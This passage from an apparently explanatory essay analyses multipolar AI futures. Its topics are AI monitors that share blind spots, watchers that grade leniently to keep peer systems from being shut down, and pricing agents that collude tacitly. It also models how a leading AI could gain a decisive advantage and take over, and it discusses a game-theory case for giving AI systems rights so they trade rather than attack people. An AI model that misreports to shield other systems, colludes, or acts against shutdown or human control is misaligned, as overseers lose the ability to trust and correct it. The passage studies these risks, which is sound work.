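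In the successful cases, the watcher's only job was to find faults, and an honest report had no stated consequences for the other system. In the peer-preservation experiments, the watcher knew that a low grade would get the other system shut down. This may mean that people should keep such information from watchers. None of these studies tested the idea directly, and a capable watcher might guess the consequences anyway.

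### From present models to superintelligence

The findings on shared mistakes are worrying to extrapolate because accurate models tend to have more similar errors. But a higher correlation doesn't always mean that more mistakes get through. The figures that Hossain and colleagues report allow a rough estimate. If two judges each have an error rate e, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is

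e² + r × e × (1 − e)

On general questions, the small models had an error rate of 34% and their errors had a correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong about 16% of the time. For GPT, Claude and Grok, the error rate was 8% and the correlation 0.56, so two of them would both be wrong about 5% of the time. On safety questions, the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones and their errors overlapped much more, so the chance that two judges are both wrong rises from about 19% for the small models to 21% for the leading ones. Better models therefore make better watchers when their accuracy improves quickly, but may make slightly worse ones when it improves only a little.

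Peer-preservation is harder to extrapolate from. The behaviour varied with the model, the amount of reasoning and the peer's record, and larger models in one family showed less of it. A superintelligence might not behave this way, or might hide it in tests. The experiments also don't test Yudkowsky's argument that AI systems would collude because each expects a share of the prize, since the models had no prize to share and made no deals. But they do reveal a gap in the incentive model of collusion, because a monitor that protects a peer without reward may not respond to a bounty.

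The pricing experiments more closely match the situation in that argument, because the agents did gain by cooperating. They show that systems far below human ability can learn to collude without communicating, so a superintelligence presumably could too. But they also show that the number of competitors, the rules of the market and the penalties all affect the result, at least when the agents can't change the rules.

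The successes and the measurements of shared error have the same limit as the earlier audits, because people either knew the right answer or could recognise it once someone pointed it out. If a panel were unanimous on a question that no person could answer, people would have no direct way to tell whether its members were right or shared a blind spot.

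## Would a balance among AI systems last, and would it protect people?

Rival AI systems can restrain each other only while none is strong enough to ignore the rest. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single agent or coalition that no other power can resist. An AI system would become one by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals together.

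A big lead in an important technology isn't necessarily decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. But in 1948, the year before that test, it had only about 50 bombs, probably too few to disarm the Soviet Union, let alone rule the world.

### Head start and doubling time

For AI, the size of a lead depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time its abilities take to double. If two systems improve at the same steady rate and one started earlier, the leader's advantage is

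advantage = 2^(head start / doubling time)

An AI system with a four-month lead over its rival is twice as capable if abilities double every four months, and 16 times as capable if they double every month. These multiples make sense only for something measurable, such as how much working software a system can write in a day.

The advantage stays constant only while both systems keep doubling at the same rate. If each instead adds 10 units of ability a month, the leader's advantage falls from five times the rival's ability (50 units to 10) to 1.4 times (140 to 100) in nine months.

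If each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before, the gap widens instead. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and the rival starts just as the leader finishes it and is twice as capable. Three and a half months later, the leader has doubled three more times while the rival has nearly finished its first doubling, so the leader is about nine times as capable.

People who expect AI systems to improve themselves at an accelerating rate tend to expect a singleton, and people who expect diminishing returns tend to expect several rivals. Some practical limits favour the second view. Training a new leading model takes months, and building a power station takes years. But developers can change the software around a model in days, and a future system might learn new skills without a full round of training.

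Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, applies the same reasoning to companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other, but if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a far more capable system. The public might then have to rely entirely on one company's model, such as Claude, for protection against that same model.

### How close the leading developers are

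Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for much more than three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

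These figures count models rather than companies. In October 2025, for example, GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5, but OpenAI made both. Scores from mid-2026 are better evidence of close competition between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Other developers are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The table shows what these gaps would mean at two rates of progress.

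| Gap | Advantage if abilities double every four months | Advantage if they double every month |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time a model led) | 1.3 | 3 |
| Four months (open-weight models behind closed ones) | 2 | 16 |
| Seven months (Chinese models behind American ones) | 3.4 | 128 |

All these rivals could still compete at the slower rate, but at the faster rate a typical American lead over China would look decisive in anything that depended mainly on AI.

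The real gaps may also be wider than these scores suggest. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. A company can keep its best system private, as OpenAI did with the model that wrote its mathematical manuscripts, and public rankings would then not show the most important lead.

### From a lead to a takeover

A leader also has to use its advantage before its rivals catch up. Winning elections or buying up the world's computer chips would probably take years, but breaking into rivals' computers and sabotaging their training could be much quicker.

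The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in a draft paper called *The Polarity Problem*. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival, and the rival, which starts later, prepares a defence. The leader ends up as the only power if

attack time < lag + defence time

If the rival is four months behind and needs one more month to build its defence, it will be safe after five months. An attack that takes three months to prepare will succeed, but one that takes six will come too late.

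Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that someone who expects the lag to last months, but attack and defence to take only days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. That figure depends almost entirely on the guess that attack and defence take days. Disabling every copy of a rival system, including any on disconnected computers, might take much longer than breaking into one company's network.

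The simple model also has only one defender, but several rivals could combine against a leader that would beat each of them alone. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* suggests measuring how much this helps by counting M equally capable systems that work together as M^(1−c) systems, where c is the difficulty of cooperating. The value of c ranges from 0, when they cooperate perfectly, to 1, when the group is no stronger than one member.

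If c is 0.5, four rivals together can match a leader twice as capable as each of them, but matching a leader 16 times as capable would take 256 rivals. A shorter doubling time could therefore turn a lead that a few companies could contain into one too large for any realistic coalition to contain.

The post's simulations support the same conclusion. Each system had, on average, a 5% chance of turning hostile. While the systems' abilities were fairly similar, having 200 systems almost always kept the chance of catastrophe at or below 1%. Once their abilities differed widely, a risk above 10% was still quite likely, even with 200 systems. The inputs were guesses, and the simulations assumed that hostile systems never helped each other. Collusion would increase the risk.

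Cooperation has been difficult for human coalitions too. In October 1805 Napoleon surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm and forced it to surrender before its Russian allies could arrive. European states formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815 before finally defeating Napoleon.

A balance may be most dangerous when it seems about to end, because of the commitment problem Fearon describes, in which a side that is falling behind attacks while it still can. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that even a false belief that a rival will soon take over the world could trigger such an attack, and several of the governments that might believe this have nuclear weapons. People could therefore suffer a catastrophic war over a feared singleton even if nobody could have built one.

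### When attack is cheaper than defence

Even if no system pulls ahead, a weak but hostile one could do great damage if attacks take few resources. The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs with those a defender needs to stop the attack. Encryption strongly favours defenders, because adding one binary digit to a secret key takes almost no extra computation and doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Germ warfare may favour attackers, who need to release a disease in only one place, while defenders have to protect people everywhere.

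Suppose hostile AI systems control 1% of the world's computing power and friendly ones control the rest. The friendly systems then have 99 times as much computing power as the hostile ones. If stopping an attack takes about as much computing power as launching it, the friendly systems should win easily. If stopping it takes 200 times as much, some attacks will get through. When the hostile share rises to 10%, the friendly systems have only nine times as much computing power as the hostile ones.

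In computer security, the balance may depend on how much both sides spend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2019 that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but may lose it when both invest heavily. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender are equally good at finding them:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
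|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | about 10% |

Better AI tools could therefore make software less safe for some years before they make it safer. Defenders also have to install fixes. Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt hospitals across England that hadn't updated their computers.

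### One system or ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that several superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values are compatible with humanity's. A single superintelligence would then give people a 10% chance of a good outcome. If there were many systems, about 10% of them would be aligned.

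If each of ten systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.1^10, or nearly 100%. Whether ten systems are safer than one therefore depends on what a single aligned or misaligned system can do.

| Chance that each system is aligned | People's chance with one system | With ten, if one hostile system can destroy everyone | With ten, if one friendly system can protect everyone |
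|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

The last two columns are extremes, and reality would probably fall between them. If one of ten equal systems were friendly, it would have a ninth of its opponents' combined resources. It could then protect people only if defence took far fewer resources than attack or if the other nine opposed each other.

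The calculation also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. Developers who use similar training methods may make the same mistake. If the ten systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance that at least one is aligned falls from 65% back to 10%.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also become casualties of a long conflict among AI systems. For example, two systems that attacked each other's electricity supply would cut off power to hospitals and water pumps too. If such conflicts were common, people might be safer accepting the one-time risk of a singleton.

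### The pressure to compete

A population of AI systems could start out friendly and become less so. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection needs only variation, inheritance of traits, and differences in how well those traits spread. AI systems would meet all three conditions, because developers copy and modify the successful ones. He expects companies and armies to favour systems that win, and fears that these systems will often deceive people or seek power.

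Suppose two AI systems begin with equal resources. One reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year. The other spends a tenth of its gains on helping people, so it grows by 90% a year. The second system holds 37% of their combined resources after ten years and 7% after 50 years.

The generous system could avoid this by reinvesting everything now and helping people later. Paul Christiano argued similarly in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) that a friendly system could usually copy whatever strategy an unfriendly one used to gain influence. But people would have to survive in the meantime, and a system that doesn't care about them could threaten to poison the air.

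Governments could also remove the disadvantage by requiring every system to spend, say, a tenth of its gains on people, so that none would fall behind by doing so. Customers shape AI systems too, just as breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by keeping the ones they liked. Both remedies work only if people or their allies keep enough power to enforce a law or choose which systems survive.

Competition between developers creates a similar problem. Planned Obsolescence considers trying to keep several companies at the same level so that none gains unaccountable power. But a close race leaves each less time to make its systems safe. A policy that makes a singleton less likely could therefore lower the chance that any of the rivals is aligned.

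### A peace that leaves people out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that if the balance holds and AI systems live in peace with each other, people could still have influence as part of a coalition, because small states often do. Historically, some small states have succeeded at this and others have failed.

In November 1884, representatives of 14 governments, none of them African, met in Berlin to discuss trade and territory in Africa. They agreed on rules for recognising each other's new claims on the African coast. By 1914 European powers controlled about 90% of the continent. Britain, France and Germany had not fought each other over it, but the peace between them did not protect the Africans whose land they took.

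Siam, now Thailand, did better. By the 1890s Britain controlled Burma to its west and France controlled Vietnam to its east. France took Laos from Siam in 1893, but three years later the two empires agreed that neither would send troops into central Siam without the other's consent. Each preferred a neutral country to a shared border. Siam lost territory at its edges but never became a colony.

Siam benefited from being a buffer between Britain and France because they didn't trust each other. AI systems that could verify each other's promises might not need a buffer. They would also have less reason to fear a shared border if they could divide resources peacefully. People would then need to have something else the systems wanted.

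### Rights for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes making it more profitable for AI systems to trade with people than to fight them. Peter Salib, a law professor, wrote it with Simon Goldstein, who also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*. The paper starts from current law, under which an AI system is property. Its owner can delete or retrain it at any time, and has a strong reason to do so if its goals differ from the owner's.

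They treat people and AI systems as two players who can each either attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything meant to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals, so it includes shutting a system down. They give the outcomes these values:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

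This is a prisoner's dilemma: whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, although both would be better off if neither attacked. If the AI leaves people alone, attacking gives them 5,000 instead of 3,000. If it attacks, fighting back gives them 1,000 instead of nothing, and the AI faces the same choice.

Threatening to punish a system does little to deter it if it already expects people to delete it. A contract not to fight doesn't help either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be shut down would work, because people would gain by withdrawing it later.

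They would instead give AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. A system could then sell a vaccine design for computing time and rely on a court to enforce the sale. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

The result depends on both sides expecting the trade to continue. Salib and Goldstein don't count gains far in the future for less, and suggest that doing so would generally just mean more trades. But if each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, a side can expect 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than it would gain by attacking. Trading beats attacking only if that chance is below 0.06%. If each trade were worth 30 instead of 3, the limit would rise to 0.6%, so the argument is much stronger if trade is very valuable.

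Peace also isn't the only stable outcome, even when both sides gain from trade. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein therefore see the new rights partly as a signal that people intend to cooperate. For the signal to work, an AI system would have to believe that the next government wouldn't repeal those rights.

Another objection is that rights would let AI systems save money until they no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system powerful enough to win a war while losing almost nothing would have no reason to respect the bargain. They would deny AI systems rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement. They would also forbid them from buying weapons or political influence, and punish violations by taking away money or permission to trade. These rules would work only while people could detect violations.

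### Law among AI systems

Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AI systems as one player. If there are several, they may respect each other's property without respecting people's. In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a farmer whose neighbours don't conclude that he will steal from them because he takes eggs from a hen. They expect laws that left most of the Earth to humans to last only while humans could enforce them, like the laws of children who govern a city of sociopaths.

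The best reply is that weaker AI systems might worry about becoming the next victims. A system that helped strong rivals take people's property would endorse a rule that those rivals could later use against it. As Welcome New Players points out, a system that was only a small part of a large economy would also lose some benefits of trade if the rules broke down.

This would deter AI systems only if they couldn't agree on a clear line between themselves and people. The European powers drew such a line in Africa, where they largely respected each other's claims for 30 years while ignoring those of African rulers. AI systems could do the same, especially if they could inspect each other's code for plans to break the agreement. The reply is more convincing if people and AI systems own companies together, lend to each other and use the same courts, because taking people's property would then disrupt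 many AI systems' business too.

### What people could offer

People now own the computers that AI systems run on and the power stations that supply them. This gives AI systems a reason to trade with people or to steal from them. Once people had sold most of their hardware, they would have little of it left to offer.

Human labour could last longer. AI systems can't yet build chip factories, repair power lines or replace broken servers without people. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, people might find work even after machines became better at every task. Suppose an hour of computing time can produce research worth $1,000, or control a robot that replaces ten faulty cables. Each cable then costs the AI system $100 in lost research, so it would do better to pay a person $50 to replace one, even if the person took an hour.

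The argument from comparative advantage works if computing time is scarce, because people don't need computer chips to live. It fails if energy is scarce, because people need energy for food and heating, and the AI system could use that energy to do the work more efficiently. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but for most owners their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

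People could also make an attack too risky. Salib and Goldstein point out that a way to shut down dangerous systems doesn't have to be perfect to deter them. In their example, peace is worth 3,000 to an AI system and a successful attack is worth 5,000. If people had more than a 40% chance of stopping the attack and leaving the system with nothing, attacking would be worth less than 3,000 on average. This works only if the system can't disable the shutdown mechanism first. The system might also fear that people would shut it down even if it behaved well.

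People might also act as referees. Two AI systems that didn't trust each other might let people hold the keys to a shared data centre, or inspect both sides' computers for forbidden weapons. People would suit this role because each system would fear them less than it feared its rival. They would lose the role if the systems found a better way to check each other, or if people could no longer understand what they were inspecting.

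All these reasons depend on AI systems needing something from people, and most would weaken as machines improved. An aligned system would want to include people even after it stopped needing their labour or hardware. But it would have to be strong enough to insist on this in negotiations with the other systems.
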